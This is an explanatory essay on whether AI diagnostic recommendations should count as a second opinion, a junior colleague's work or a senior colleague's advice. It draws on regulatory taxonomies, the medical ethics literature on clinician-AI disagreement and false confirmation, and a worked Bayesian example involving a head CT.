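# Second opinion, junior colleague or senior colleague: the role of AI recommendations in clinical decisions

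## What the three roles mean in medicine

An AI recommendation in medicine is a diagnosis, risk estimate or proposed treatment that software produces for one patient and shows to a clinician. The clinician in charge makes the final decision and signs for it. *Avoiding the AI ‘Off-Switch’* (Lawton, Porter and Habli, 2025), a British white paper on how such tools affect clinicians, begins their history with the expert systems of the 1980s and 1990s, which applied "if-then" rules drawn from human expertise. Developers now mostly train models on data instead, and the products range from programs that read photographs of the retina to programs that converse with patients.

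The question of how much an AI recommendation should count rarely comes up unless the recommendation differs from what the clinician would otherwise have concluded or done. For example, a doctor in an emergency department may read a CT scan of a patient's head as normal, while software flags a possible bleed inside the skull on the same scan. This can be called a disagreement without implying that the software believes anything. Somebody then has to decide how much weight to give the recommendation. Doctors have long made similar decisions about each other's judgments. They ask colleagues for second opinions, check the work of trainees, and normally follow the advice of their seniors. Each of these practices offers a role that an AI might fill.

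### From measurements to decisions without a clinician

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF, 2025) distinguishes three types of software output. The first is data, such as the volume of an organ or a scan with the noise removed. The second is a recommended step in the workflow, such as an imaging technique or an additional test. The third, a "clinical interpretation or intervention", bears directly on the patient's condition or treatment. The flag on the head CT is of this third type, since the forum's examples include detections as well as probabilities, diagnoses, disease stages and recommended dosages.

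Medical billing uses a finer scale. The American Medical Association (AMA) maintains Current Procedural Terminology (CPT), the codes US doctors use to report their services. The AMA's *CPT Appendix S*, which the code panel revised in May 2026, sorts AI software by its output and the part that output plays in care. The panel has accepted 43 codes under this scheme, according to the AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech*. Assistive software supplies relevant data without a score, category or conclusion, so a physician still has to interpret the data. Augmentative software produces something beyond a sum or average of its inputs, typically a risk score or index, but draws no conclusion from it. Autonomous software interprets the data itself, at one of three levels. At Level I, it recommends a definitive diagnosis or a specific course of management, and a physician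 must judge whether to implement or reject it. At Level II, an action is pending, and the physician gets a reasonable opportunity, such as an alert, to stop it. At Level III, the software starts the action, which continues unless a physician intervenes.

Moving from Level I to Level II reverses the effect of doing nothing. A busy doctor who ignores a Level I recommendation in effect rejects it, but ignoring a Level II alert lets the treatment go ahead.

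The AMA and IMDRF use "autonomous" differently. The AMA applies it to software that reaches an interpretation without a physician's involvement, even if a physician then decides what to do. IMDRF reserves it for outputs that affect care without a user's intervention, and would class a Level I recommendation as non-autonomous. Its scale also has a middle category, conditional autonomy, for software that filters out normal findings by itself and sends only the abnormal ones to a clinician.

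Outputs at both ends of the range fall outside the definition of an AI recommendation. A bare measurement contains no judgment about what is wrong with the patient or what to do. When software acts without a clinician, nobody can disagree with it at the moment of decision, although a supervisor may object afterwards. Risk scores meet the definition, but they are an awkward case because an estimated risk of 12 percent conflicts with a doctor's plan only if somebody has set a threshold above which doctors should act. Whoever sets that threshold has already made part of the decision about how the score will affect care.

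### Responsibility, accountability and liability

People often use responsibility, accountability and liability interchangeably, which confuses arguments about AI in medicine. Responsibility is having charge of a task. The emergency doctor is responsible for reading the scan and deciding whether the patient goes home. Accountability is the duty to explain and justify that decision to the patient, an employer or a professional regulator. The General Medical Council (GMC), which regulates doctors in the United Kingdom, says in *Delegation and referral* that doctors who apply its standards with judgement, in good faith and in patients' interests "will be able to explain and justify" what they did. Accountability applies even if nobody is harmed. Liability is the legal duty to compensate for harm, and it can fall on someone who never saw the scan, such as the hospital that employs the doctor.

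A patient who sues for negligence usually has to show that the practitioner fell below the standard of care, meaning what a reasonably careful practitioner would have done in the circumstances. A bad outcome is not enough, because a careful doctor can miss a faint bleed and still meet the standard. English courts have a version of this test from *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), which Lawton and colleagues cite for its reference to "a responsible body of medical opinion".

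### How doctors treat each other's views

When one doctor asks another for a view on a patient, the American Academy of Family Physicians calls the request a consultation and the answer an "advisory opinion". Under the AAFP's *Consultations, Referrals, and Transfers of Care* (2019), the consulted physician makes written recommendations, and the requesting physician then decides on treatment, considering those recommendations along with their own judgement, the patient's preferences and any other relevant factors. In a referral, by contrast, the physician who accepts it takes over the management of a condition and becomes accountable for the care plan. The AMA's *Consultations, Referral & Second Opinions* (2022) asks physicians who give an opinion to explain their reasons clearly to the patient. The consulted physician often knows more than the one asking, but that alone does not make the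 opinion an instruction. An emergency doctor who consults a neurologist about a headache, for example, still decides how to treat the patient.

Radiology residents, who are qualified doctors still training in the specialty, work under supervision but often read scans alone at night. Hospital policy at the University of Toledo (2023) treats such a reading as preliminary and requires attending radiologists, the fully trained specialists, to review residents' interpretations. Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, reinforces this arrangement by paying for the interpretation of a scan only if a physician other than a resident performed or reviewed it. The federal rule that sets this condition, reprinted in CustomsMobile's *Teaching setting requirements for the interpretation of diagnostic radiology*, makes an exception for some training sites outside metropolitan areas.

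Supervision leaves some of the responsibility with the junior doctor, however. The US requirements for residency programmes, reproduced in LSU GME's *The Learning and Working Environment*, make the attending physician "ultimately responsible" for the patient and require every physician to share in the accountability for their own efforts. The GMC divides accountability in a similar way. A doctor who delegates care is accountable for the decision to delegate, the instructions and the steps taken to keep the patient safe but, if the care was properly delegated, not for what the colleague then does or fails to do. A doctor who is also the responsible consultant remains accountable for the patient's overall management.

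The senior role has fewer written rules. In a British hospital, a "consultant" is a senior specialist in charge of patients, whereas in American usage the word means a physician whom another doctor consults. Trainees normally act on a consultant's advice unless they have a reason not to, such as a change in the patient's condition since the call. The GMC expect doctors who delegate to encourage colleagues to learn the local protocols for senior review, and anyone who cannot carry out a delegated task safely to seek help or ask a more experienced colleague to take over. Lawton and colleagues have this kind of standing in mind when they describe an AI as a "senior colleague" with whom clinicians would always have to agree or to whom they would have to defer, and they advise against giving AI that role.

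Carried over to an AI, the three roles give different answers to four questions.

| | Second-opinion role | Junior role | Senior role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks whom? | Each assessment tests the other | The clinician checks the AI's work before it counts | The AI's view is the benchmark for the clinician's |
| What happens by default in a disagreement? | Neither view stands; the clinician looks again, then decides | The clinician's view stands | The AI's view stands |
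| Who must justify a departure? | The clinician, whichever view they adopt | Nobody needs a special reason to reject the AI's work; the clinician must be able to defend accepting it | The clinician who overrules the AI |
| Who answers for harm? | The clinician for the weighing, the adviser for the advice | The clinician for the checking, the junior for the work | The senior for the advice, the clinician for any departure from it |

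The last row describes people and does not fully apply to software. A consulted neurologist, a resident and a consultant can each appear before a regulator and explain themselves. Software has no professional registration to lose and no duty to explain, so the manufacturer, the hospital or the clinician has to take on the share of accountability that a human in the same role would carry. The gap is widest in the senior role, where the AI gains authority over the decision but nobody automatically gains the accountability that a human senior would have. Lawton and colleagues use the term "liability sink" for a clinician who absorbs the legal blame without having had real control over the software.

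### One head CT in each role

Suppose a 74-year-old woman who takes a blood thinner has fallen and has a headache. The doctor has read her scan as normal and plans to send her home. The software has flagged a small bright area that could be fresh blood or a harmless calcium deposit, and nobody knows yet which it is.

If the AI has the junior role, its flag is a draft finding. The doctor opens the flagged images, concludes that the area is calcium, dismisses the flag and discharges the patient. The doctor doesn't have to justify the dismissal beyond what any discharge requires. If the patient returns the next day with a large bleed, the main questions will be whether the doctor really looked at the flagged area and whether a careful doctor would have recognised blood there.

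The software's flag is harder to dismiss when the doctor treats it as a second opinion. It now counts as much as the view of a colleague at the next screen who thinks she sees blood, so the doctor has to look again and ask why it was raised. A colleague could explain her reading, but software may not be able to. IMDRF grades software on this, from logic that a user can follow and evaluate, through partial aids such as a saliency map (an overlay showing which parts of the image influenced the output), to a black box. The doctor may also have facts that the software lacked, such as an older scan. If the two readings still conflict, the doctor can repeat the scan after a few hours or ask a radiologist. The philosophers Kempt and Nagel would require the doctor to consult a second human physician in such cases, under what they call the rule of disagreement. Afterwards the doctor should be able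 to say how they weighed the two readings, even if they followed the software.

If the AI has the senior role, the doctor keeps the patient in hospital, stops her blood thinner and calls the neurosurgeons unless there is a reason to do otherwise. An old scan with the same bright spot in the same place would be a reason. Being unable to see the bleed is hardly one, since the AI was given the senior role because it may detect what the doctor misses. If the flag is false, the woman has spent a night in hospital without a drug she needs, and the doctor can point to the recommendation. But if the doctor overrules the AI and the bleed is real, the medical record will contain the warning and the doctor's decision to reject it.

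In all three versions the doctor read the scan before seeing the flag. *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers* (Partridge, Gillespie and colleagues, 2025) notes that how clinicians use an AI's output may depend on whether they consult it before or after making their own assessment. If the flag had come first, the doctor might have adopted it without forming a view, and no disagreement would have been noticed.

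This tendency to accept a machine's output with too little scrutiny is called automation bias. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), in its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), divides the resulting mistakes into errors of commission, in which the clinician follows incorrect advice, and errors of omission, in which the clinician fails to act because no prompt appeared. With software that checks head CTs for bleeds, admitting a healthy patient because of a false flag would be an error of commission, and missing a real bleed because the software flagged nothing would be an error of omission. The FDA adds that urgency makes the bias worse, since the user has too little time to consider other information. An AI can therefore change roles without anyone deciding that it should. For example, a doctor who is supposed to check the software's output as a junior colleague's work,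 but has no time to open the images, ends up deferring to it as if it were a senior colleague.

### Why "decision support" leaves the questions open

Manufacturers, regulators and hospitals commonly call all of this software "decision support", a term too broad to show which role a tool plays. The FDA acknowledges that people use the term broadly and in different ways, and repeats a 2014 list that includes computerised alerts, clinical guidelines, order sets, documentation templates and diagnostic support. Lawton and colleagues note that in British usage the category ranges from tools that display relevant information to tools that recommend a treatment. In dermatology, Partridge and colleagues find that "assist", "augment" and "aid" are similarly loose terms.

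American law does distinguish between types of decision support software, but to determine which to regulate as medical devices. Software is exempt if it meets four criteria. It must not analyse medical images or certain other signals, so a tool for reading head CTs is a device whatever role a hospital gives it. It must work with medical information like that in patient records and clinical guidelines. The other two criteria relate more closely to roles. The software must support or provide recommendations to a health professional, which the FDA interprets as excluding software meant to "replace or direct" the professional's judgement. It must also be intended to let the professional independently review the basis of a recommendation rather than rely primarily on it. The FDA does not think software for critical, time-sensitive decisions can meet this last criterion, because the professional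 is unlikely to have time for the review.

Software that fails a criterion may still reach the market as a regulated device, and people will still call it decision support. The criteria also concern what the manufacturer intends the software to do. They do not cover whose reading stands overnight in a hospital, what a doctor should record after dismissing a flag, or whom a court should order to pay.

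The word "support" places the decision with the clinician, but so does each of the three roles. The doctor with the head CT has the final say whether the flag counts as a draft, a colleague's view or a senior's advice. The roles differ in the default and in the consequences of departing from it. Those consequences can be serious even for a tool that everyone regards as a mere aid. Lawton and colleagues point out that if a clinician rejects an AI recommendation and the patient comes to harm, the reason for the rejection will be an obvious subject for cross-examination. The clinician would then have to justify the departure, as the senior role requires, even though no one had assigned the software that role.

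## Whether an AI can give a second opinion

The same burden can fall on a clinician when a hospital gives its AI the more modest role of second opinion. Kempt and Nagel (2021) explain why in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*. They accept much of the case for using AI this way. Diagnostic software is fast and cheap to run, and if it soon matches the average physician, refusing to use it would mean worse diagnoses for lack of a procedure for using it. But they see a problem when the software and the physician disagree.

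### Disagreement between equals

Kempt and Nagel sort second opinions by what prompts them. A patient may ask for one because they distrust the first diagnosis or want to know whether a treatment is necessary. A physician may ask a colleague, often informally, to be surer of a diagnosis or to draw on special expertise. The type of case may also require one, as in German breast cancer screening, where a second expert checks the first reading because doctors often disagree and both false positives and false negatives harm patients.

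In each kind, the second physician must take as much care as if making the first diagnosis. This requirement distinguishes a second opinion from casual advice and excludes some software. Kempt and Nagel count only systems that can form a complete diagnosis from the evidence, because if a program only supplies background information, the physician is still the only one making a diagnosis. A system that flags a single finding, such as a bleed on a head CT, is a borderline case, but the argument about disagreement applies equally to it.

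Two fully licensed physicians looking at the same evidence are what philosophers call epistemic peers: neither is better placed to judge the question. Kempt and Nagel adopt the "equal weight" view, which holds that peers who disagree should give each other's opinions as much weight as their own and so become less confident. If an emergency doctor reads a head CT as normal and an equally qualified colleague sees blood, the doctor, who makes the final decision, has to justify departing from the colleague's opinion. If the colleague also reads the scan as normal, Kempt and Nagel think the doctor has no reason to suspect a mistake and is justified in the diagnosis, even if it later proves wrong.

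Physicians can bear this burden because they can exchange reasons. The doctor can ask the colleague where she sees blood and show her the same bright spot on an old scan. She may withdraw her reading or defend it, or they may agree to scan the patient again. Kempt and Nagel see this exchange as part of what makes both physicians experts, since they take expertise to be skill in drawing conclusions from evidence that others can challenge. A colleague's track record shows that she is usually right, but it doesn't settle who is right about this patient.

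### Why an AI's dissent burdens the clinician

The systems Kempt and Nagel have in mind find correlations in training data and do not offer causal reasons for a diagnosis. Explanation techniques narrow this gap. LIME, for example, estimates which features of an input most influenced the output, and Kempt and Nagel concede that such features come relatively close to reasons. But the doctor still has to interpret them. If the technique highlights a bright area on a scan, the doctor supplies the idea that the area might be blood, so the doctor's own assumptions enter into a reading that was supposed to test them. The doctor also cannot argue with the system. The doctor could adjust the software's settings until its output looked sensible, but the software would then no longer be a check on the doctor.

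An AI is therefore not a peer, and Kempt and Nagel conclude that this makes the clinician's position worse. The hospital installed the software to check the doctor's diagnosis, so the doctor may not dismiss its output, yet can neither learn the grounds for it nor refute them. Physicians owe each other reasons, but here only the doctor can give any. The doctor must either adopt a diagnosis they cannot confirm or reject it without being able to explain fully why. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from thyroid care, in which an endocrinologist judges a nodule to be a benign cyst but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. To overrule the tool, the endocrinologist has to document and justify the decision not to take a biopsy.

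One of the two replies Kempt and Nagel discuss comes from the ethicist Matthias Braun and colleagues, who deny that the burden shifts. They argue that diagnosis is uncertain anyway, and that the physician's task of weighing conflicting evidence is the same when some of it comes from an AI. Kempt and Nagel answer that an output treated as mere evidence is no longer a second opinion. That is true on their definition, but it doesn't show that clinicians would be wrong to treat AI outputs as evidence. A blood test can also contradict a doctor's diagnosis, and nobody expects it to come with supporting reasons.

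The other reply is that a sufficiently accurate AI needs no reasons. Doctors prescribe drugs whose workings they only partly understand, and society has rules for compensating patients harmed by them. Kempt and Nagel respond that accuracy can decide a disagreement in favour of one side but cannot resolve it. They add that if the physician stops making their own diagnosis, nobody can answer for a mistake.

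### The rule of disagreement

Kempt and Nagel's solution is a rule of disagreement. A physician may proceed if the AI confirms the diagnosis with high enough confidence, but must get a second opinion from another physician if the AI contradicts it. The emergency doctor, for example, could discharge a patient if the software also found nothing on her scan, but would have to call a radiologist if it flagged a bleed. The rule doesn't specify how large a difference counts as a contradiction. Kempt and Nagel write in one place of an AI that "contradicts" the physician and in another of opinions that deviate "too far".

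Kempt and Nagel support the rule with an analogy. A physician asks a colleague with an excellent record for a second opinion. The colleague gives a different diagnosis, then dies in an accident before the two can discuss it. In their view, we would not allow the physician to adopt the dead colleague's diagnosis, because the colleague can no longer bear responsibility for it.

The analogy supports the rule less than it seems to. If the colleague had agreed with the physician and then died, she could not bear responsibility for that opinion either, yet the rule's logic would let the physician go ahead. If the problem is the lack of a responsible adviser, it exists whether or not the adviser agreed. The two cases differ because a physician can give their own reasons for a diagnosis they already held, but not for an unexplained one they switched to.

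The rule also depends on the physician making a diagnosis first. In a blog post, *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions*, Kempt and Nagel recognise that physicians might consult the AI first and then work backwards to a matching diagnosis. To prevent this, they suggest software that responds only once the physician has committed to a view, along with an appeal to professional ethics. They exempt places without doctors, where they think the need for any diagnosis outweighs the concern about responsibility. Luxton (2022), in *AI decision-support*, sees the proposal as a way of keeping a physician in the loop even as the software becomes more autonomous.

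### Agreement and false confirmation

Jongsma and Sand (2022), in *Agree to disagree*, argue that agreement needs justification. A physician who asks for a second opinion already has to explain why they were unsure and why they chose that colleague. If the colleague agrees, the physician still needs to know why. Two doctors can reach the same diagnosis by different rules of thumb or by coincidence, and only an exchange of reasons will reveal this. An opaque AI cannot explain its agreement any better than its disagreement. Jongsma and Sand accept that the problem is milder in simple visual tasks such as recognising skin cancer, where it is well understood how the features the model detects relate to the disease.

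They argue that if agreement and disagreement carry the same burden, the rule should require another physician in both cases. The AI would then slow diagnosis instead of saving time, and they see this as a reason to reject the rule. They would rather make systems more interpretable and train doctors to watch for declining accuracy and poor data.

*AI and XAI Second Opinion* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) describes Jongsma and Sand as arguing for a second human opinion in every case, although their reply presents that outcome as an objection to the rule of disagreement. The paper's own contribution is to name the error central to the dispute, false confirmation, in which the AI validates a clinician's incorrect decision. The rule cannot catch this error because it brings in a second physician only when the AI and the clinician disagree.

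How much this matters depends on whether the clinician and the AI tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each is wrong in 100 of 1,000 yes-or-no diagnoses. If their errors are unrelated, the AI will also be wrong in about 10 of the clinician's 100 mistaken cases. They will agree in about 820 cases, including those 10, so about 1.2 percent of the diagnoses they agree on will be wrong. Agreement is then good evidence that a diagnosis is correct, as Kempt and Nagel assume, and the rule sends about 90 of the clinician's 100 errors to another physician.

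If half of the AI's errors fall on cases the clinician also gets wrong, the two agree in 900 cases and are both wrong in 50 of them. The error rate among agreed cases rises to about 5.6 percent, and the rule catches at most half of the clinician's errors. The rule also sends only 100 cases to a second physician instead of 180, which would look like an improvement to a hospital that tracked only the number of referrals.

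In practice, a doctor and an AI are likely to share errors. A faint bleed is hard for both to detect, and developers often train models on clinicians' judgments. A language model that has read the doctor's provisional diagnosis may simply repeat it.

*Cognitive Challenges in Human-AI Collaboration* (Rosenbacke, 2025) reports a small experiment in which eleven physicians diagnosed recurrent ear infections in children, first alone, then with an AI's diagnosis, and finally with an explanation as well. They made 330 diagnoses, and in more than two thirds of the errors, the AI had confirmed a physician's wrong judgment. In the other errors, the physician and the AI disagreed. Rosenbacke calls it a true conflict error when a physician who is wrong ignores the AI's correct advice, and a false conflict error when a physician who was right switches to the AI's wrong diagnosis. Interviews suggested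 that physicians trusted the AI blindly when it confirmed their view.

The result comes from eleven doctors and one condition, and the share would change with the accuracy of the AI. In a false confirmation the physician was already wrong, so the result doesn't mean that the AI caused two thirds of the errors. But the AI may remove the doubt that would have led the physician to look again or ask a colleague. AHRQ, the US agency for research on healthcare quality, likewise lists confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits one's existing beliefs, among the risks of using AI in diagnosis.

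Rosenbacke and colleagues advise physicians to decide before they consult the AI, and recommend prompts to remind physicians of false confirmation. Deciding first stops the AI's output from shaping the doctor's reading, but it can't help with a scan that both would misread independently. To find those errors, someone would have to review a sample of the cases in which the doctor and the AI agreed.

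### How human second opinions work in practice

A second commentary in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, which published the original article, questions whether physicians actually exchange reasons when they request a second opinion. If they often don't, Kempt and Nagel are holding AI to a standard that human colleagues often fail to meet.

Professional guidance partly supports this doubt. CMPA, which advises and defends Canadian doctors in legal matters, tells treating physicians only that a follow-up discussion "may be warranted" if a consultant's advice doesn't seem appropriate. The consultant may well give reasons in writing, but discussing them is optional under this guidance.

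The reasons people give can also be incomplete. Critics of AI in science object that nobody can guarantee that an opaque system used only the relevant features of its input. In *Living with Uncertainty*, Peters (2024) replies that human classifiers offer no such guarantee either, since irrelevant features can influence them unconsciously. A radiologist who says she identified blood by the shape of a bright area may be sincere but wrong about what caught her eye.

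Kempt and Nagel partly answer this by requiring experts only to cite evidence and medical theory that a peer can examine, not to report their mental processes. A doctor who doubts a consultant's letter can also usually telephone the consultant, even if few do. Their standard is easier to defend as a claim about what must be possible when doctors disagree than as a description of ordinary practice.

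### Delay and a third view

The rule has practical drawbacks even if the argument for it is sound. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) describes a hypothetical 75-year-old with a small clot in the lung and a history of bleeding. An AI recommends a full dose of blood thinners, while the physician prefers to monitor the patient without treatment. Waiting for another physician could harm the patient, because a lung clot has to be treated promptly. The second physician might also propose a third course, such as a drug that dissolves clots. The two physicians could then discuss their reasons, but the disagreement with the AI would remain.

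Kempt and Nagel wrote their rule for diagnosis, and Pozzi and colleagues extend it to treatment, where there is more room for a third view. The objection about time applies to both. A doctor who suspects a bleed in the skull at three in the morning may have no second physician to ask, and Kempt and Nagel's exemption covers only places with no doctor at all.

Patients could make such conflicts more common. In the health publication *STAT*, Manrai and Rodman cite a large survey in which more than half of American adults reported entering their own health information into a language model. Kempt and Nagel apply their rule to second opinions whether patients or doctors seek them. If a chatbot's answer counted as a second opinion, each patient who arrived with a conflicting diagnosis would be entitled to another physician's time.

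### Meaningful disagreement

Three months after the first article appeared, the two philosophers and Jan-Christoph Heilinger published *I'm afraid I can't let you do that, Doctor* (Kempt, Heilinger and Nagel, 2022), which demands less of the AI. They begin by distinguishing disagreements from errors, using three example patients from breast cancer detection. With the first patient, the physician has copied the treatment history wrongly, so the AI's output conflicts with the physician's plan. With the second, the software malfunctions, misreading the images and reporting late-stage cancer in a woman with no symptoms. In both cases, the remedy is to follow the side that made no error. With the third, the physician sees no cancer, the AI indicates an early stage, and the evidence could support either conclusion.

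Only the third conflict can be a meaningful disagreement. Between people, such a disagreement requires each side to accept that the other is reasonable and that its own knowledge is limited. The question must also be open to debate, though the two sides need not reach agreement. An AI's suggested diagnosis can form part of a meaningful disagreement if the physician can understand how it was reached well enough to recognize it as an assessment of the evidence. Kempt and colleagues also accept surprising results from methods that physicians cannot follow in detail, such as the statistical analysis of patterns in medical images, provided the physician deliberately asked for the analysis.

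This is a considerable concession. In the first article, an interpretable output did not amount to reasons because the physician had to read the reasons into it, but in the second it is enough that the physician can do so. Kempt and colleagues also let the physician break the tie, which they call the "prerogative to be wrong", and they do not repeat the demand for a second physician. A physician who rejects a reasonable AI diagnosis must still give reasons, but this duty comes from moral responsibility for the patient and doesn't depend on the AI having the standing of an expert.

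They also separate responsibility from blame. If the physician and the AI agree on a wrong diagnosis without any malfunction or carelessness, the physician remains responsible but may deserve less blame than one who never consulted the AI. This reduces the consequences of false confirmation for the physician but not for the patient.

The scheme is harder to apply in practice than in theory, because a doctor facing an unexpected flag usually doesn't yet know whether it comes from a malfunction or a faint bleed, and most of the doctor's work is finding that out.

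### Language models and responsibility

Kempt and Nagel's examples are mainly programs that classify images of melanomas and breast cancer. A language model can write out an argument for its diagnosis and respond to objections. If a doctor points out that the bright spot on a head CT also appears on a scan from two years ago, the model can withdraw its suggestion of a bleed and explain that fresh blood would not have been there so long.

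This meets much of the original requirement. The written argument may not describe the computation that produced the diagnosis, but Kempt and Nagel don't ask human experts to describe theirs. The doctor can check whether the old scan exists and whether the spot is in the same place. So opacity alone no longer seems enough reason to deny that an AI can exchange reasons.

Whether an AI takes part as a peer would is less clear. A colleague is a useful check if they give way only to good arguments, and only experiments can show whether a given model does the same or changes its answer when the doctor just repeats an objection. An AI's explanations may also persuade doctors when they shouldn't. Digital Health Insights (2026) describes a study in *Nature Medicine* in which primary care physicians and laypeople diagnosed skin lesions from images with various kinds of AI help, and explanations appeared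 to do more harm than good in some situations. According to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's Department of Biomedical Informatics (DBMI), physicians deferred especially strongly when they saw a language model's explanation before forming their own judgment. A fluent explanation of a wrong diagnosis may be harder to resist than a flag with no explanation, although Kempt and Nagel feared an AI that could not explain itself.

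Better explanations won't make a language model responsible for its recommendations. It can produce the sentence "I take responsibility", but like other software, it can't answer to a regulator.

An AI's explanations can still help the clinician in charge. Suppose the colleague in Kempt and Nagel's analogy had left a letter setting out her evidence in full before she died. She could no longer answer for her diagnosis, but the physician could check each step, adopt the diagnosis if convinced, and justify it to the patient without her. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (2026) likewise argues that the ability to explain the decision is what matters, and that even opaque systems are compatible with this if they do not reduce people to checking outputs.

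But the letter would not replace the colleague's share of responsibility for her advice, and a language model's explanation cannot provide it either.

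## Whether the more accurate adviser should be treated as senior

Kempt and Nagel were considering software about as good as an average physician. Software that is better than the physician seems an obvious fit for the senior role, since trainees follow consultants for much the same reason. Whether greater accuracy justifies that role depends on what we can infer about a single patient from the accuracy figures.

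### The duty to defer

Bjerring and Busch, in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, base a doctor's duty to defer to AI on how doctors treat human experts. A general practitioner who is unsure how to read an MRI scan should adopt an MRI expert's reading, because the expert knows more, diagnoses more reliably and predicts better. By the same reasoning, the expert should align their verdict with the output of an AI that surpasses them in all these respects. The duty holds only if everything else is equal. Bjerring and Busch allow that practical know-how that no software can encode, or a patient's right to refuse AI-assisted care, might excuse a doctor from it.

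Bjerring and Busch assume in this argument that the AI is superior. They reason about a future system with access to more information than any human expert, and they set aside the problems of the systems they knew, such as results that other researchers could not reproduce. They conclude that a doctor who follows an opaque AI cannot share information and deliberation with the patient as patient-centred medicine requires. They want doctors, patients and policymakers to discuss how far to accept that loss, rather than simply recommending deference.

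One of their footnotes describes a practical limit on the duty. In a study of retinal disease, an AI made errors in 5.5 percent of its referral recommendations, compared with 6.7 and 6.8 percent for the two best specialists. But the differences between the AI and clinicians shrank considerably when the clinicians could also use the patient's history and notes. A junior doctor who knows little about the patient may therefore have more reason to defer to the AI than an experienced doctor who knows the patient well.

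In *On the Ethics of Algorithmic Decision-Making in Healthcare*, Grote and Berens (2020) consider a case in which a dermatologist and an algorithm classify the same skin lesion differently, with similar confidence, and the dermatologist cannot inspect the algorithm's reasoning. They say that "deferring would seem like a reasonable choice", since several expert clinicians probably supplied the opinions used to train and validate the algorithm. The dermatologist is then somewhat like a doctor outvoted by a panel, though the algorithm may share that panel's mistakes. Pozzi and colleagues quote the remark about deferring and class Grote and Berens among the advocates of deference, although Grote and Berens mainly argue that such algorithms bring trade-offs rather than straightforwardly better decisions.

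### The power to overrule

The opposing position is that the clinician should have the final say. Its supporters often appeal to "meaningful human control", an idea from debates about autonomous weapons that people should stay in control of important decisions and so remain morally responsible for them. Pozzi and colleagues grant that under this arrangement a clinician can stop an AI's error, nobody has to wait for another opinion, and patients may accept the technology more readily.

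Accuracy alone also gives a reason for human control. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) argues that someone has to notice when an AI is working outside its field or lacks relevant evidence. This is a risk in dermatology. According to *Human-AI interaction in skin cancer diagnosis*, algorithms have outperformed experienced dermatologists at classifying images in constrained settings but can be sensitive to shifts in the data, as when a clinic's patients differ from those in the training set. In *Doctors and engineers are asking*, Williamson-Lee describes how the dermatologist Adewole Adamson examined a mole that looked strange to him but that an algorithm rated as low risk. He knew that the patient was already at high risk of melanoma, took a biopsy, and found an early melanoma.

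Pozzi and colleagues complain that rules protecting clinicians' power to overrule an AI give no guidance on when to use it. One international guideline, for example, calls for mechanisms to overrule an AI's predictions "when necessary". A doctor who distrusts software may judge this necessary every time and so lose the benefit of a reliable system. To show that overruling can do harm, they cite the 2015 crash of the Smiler rollercoaster at the British theme park Alton Towers, which seriously injured five people after a person overrode a computerised safety system. They acknowledge that the example comes from outside medicine and that researchers have largely neglected cases in which a clinician harms a patient by overruling a correct AI.

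Lange says a user should defer to the AI unless the question lies outside the domain in which the AI has been shown to be reliable, there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable human or AI disagrees, or the user has independent reasons that the AI plausibly did not take into account. This gives the AI the role of senior colleague, with exceptions. Adamson's knowledge of his patient would fit the last exception if the algorithm assessed only the mole.

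The list is more useful than "when necessary", but it doesn't help Grote and Berens's dermatologist. She is about as reliable as the algorithm, so she need not defer to it, and the list doesn't cover what she should do instead. It also omits how common the disease is among patients like hers, which can matter more than which reader is more accurate.

### One disagreement in numbers

Sensitivity is the share of patients with a disease whom a reader, human or machine, flags. Specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom the reader clears. Suppose an AI has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, while the clinician's figures are 0.80 and 0.90. Suppose also that their errors are independent given the patient's true state. Among patients with the disease, the AI is then no likelier to miss the ones the clinician misses than the ones the clinician catches. Among patients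 without it, the AI is no likelier to raise a false alarm when the clinician does.

The AI now flags a patient whom the clinician would clear. Let p be the share of such patients who have the disease, before anyone has read a scan. Bayes' theorem gives the chance that this patient has it:

P(disease) = p × 0.90 × 0.20 ÷ [p × 0.90 × 0.20 + (1 − p) × 0.05 × 0.90]

The term p × 0.90 × 0.20 covers patients with the disease whom the AI catches and the clinician misses. The term (1 − p) × 0.05 × 0.90 covers patients without it whom the AI flags and the clinician clears.

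If 1 percent of such patients have the disease, the probability of disease after these readings is 0.0018 ÷ (0.0018 + 0.04455), or about 4 percent. If half of them have it, the probability is 0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0.0225), or 80 percent. So when the same two readers disagree in the same way, the disease can be unlikely in one clinic and likely in another. The results for the other combinations of readings are as follows.

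| Readings | Chance of disease if 1% have it | Chance of disease if 50% have it |
|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 59% | 99% |
| AI flags, clinician clears | 4% | 80% |
| Clinician flags, AI clears | 0.8% | 46% |
| Both clear | 0.02% | 2% |

An AI's average accuracy does not show which kinds of disagreement with a clinician it gets right. Among 10,000 patients of whom 1 percent have the disease, the AI and the clinician disagree about 1,412 times, and the AI is right in 68 percent of those disagreements. Nearly all of these successes come from clearing patients whom the clinician wrongly flagged. In the roughly 464 cases where the AI flags a patient and the clinician clears them, only 18 patients have the disease. The 68 percent figure therefore does not prove that a hospital's clinicians should defer to the AI.

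This doesn't mean the clinician should ignore the flag, which has raised the chance of disease to 4 percent from the clinician's own estimate of well under 1 percent. A further test that would reliably find the disease is worth doing if missing a case is more than about 25 times as bad as testing a healthy patient. For the woman with the head CT, who takes a blood thinner, a repeat scan is a small burden and a missed bleed could kill her. Surgery would be harder to justify at a 4 percent chance.

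The result changes if the readers share errors, and the direction depends on which errors they share. If both have trouble detecting faint disease, so that the AI catches only half of the cases the clinician misses instead of 90 percent, the chance of disease after a lone AI flag in the 1 percent group falls from 4 to about 2 percent. If instead the same harmless features mislead both readers, so that half of the AI's false alarms occur in patients the clinician also wrongly flags, a lone AI flag is less likely to be a false alarm, and the chance of disease rises to about 7 percent. With both kinds of overlap, it returns to 4 percent. A hospital would need to compare the two readers on the same patients to learn which pattern it has.

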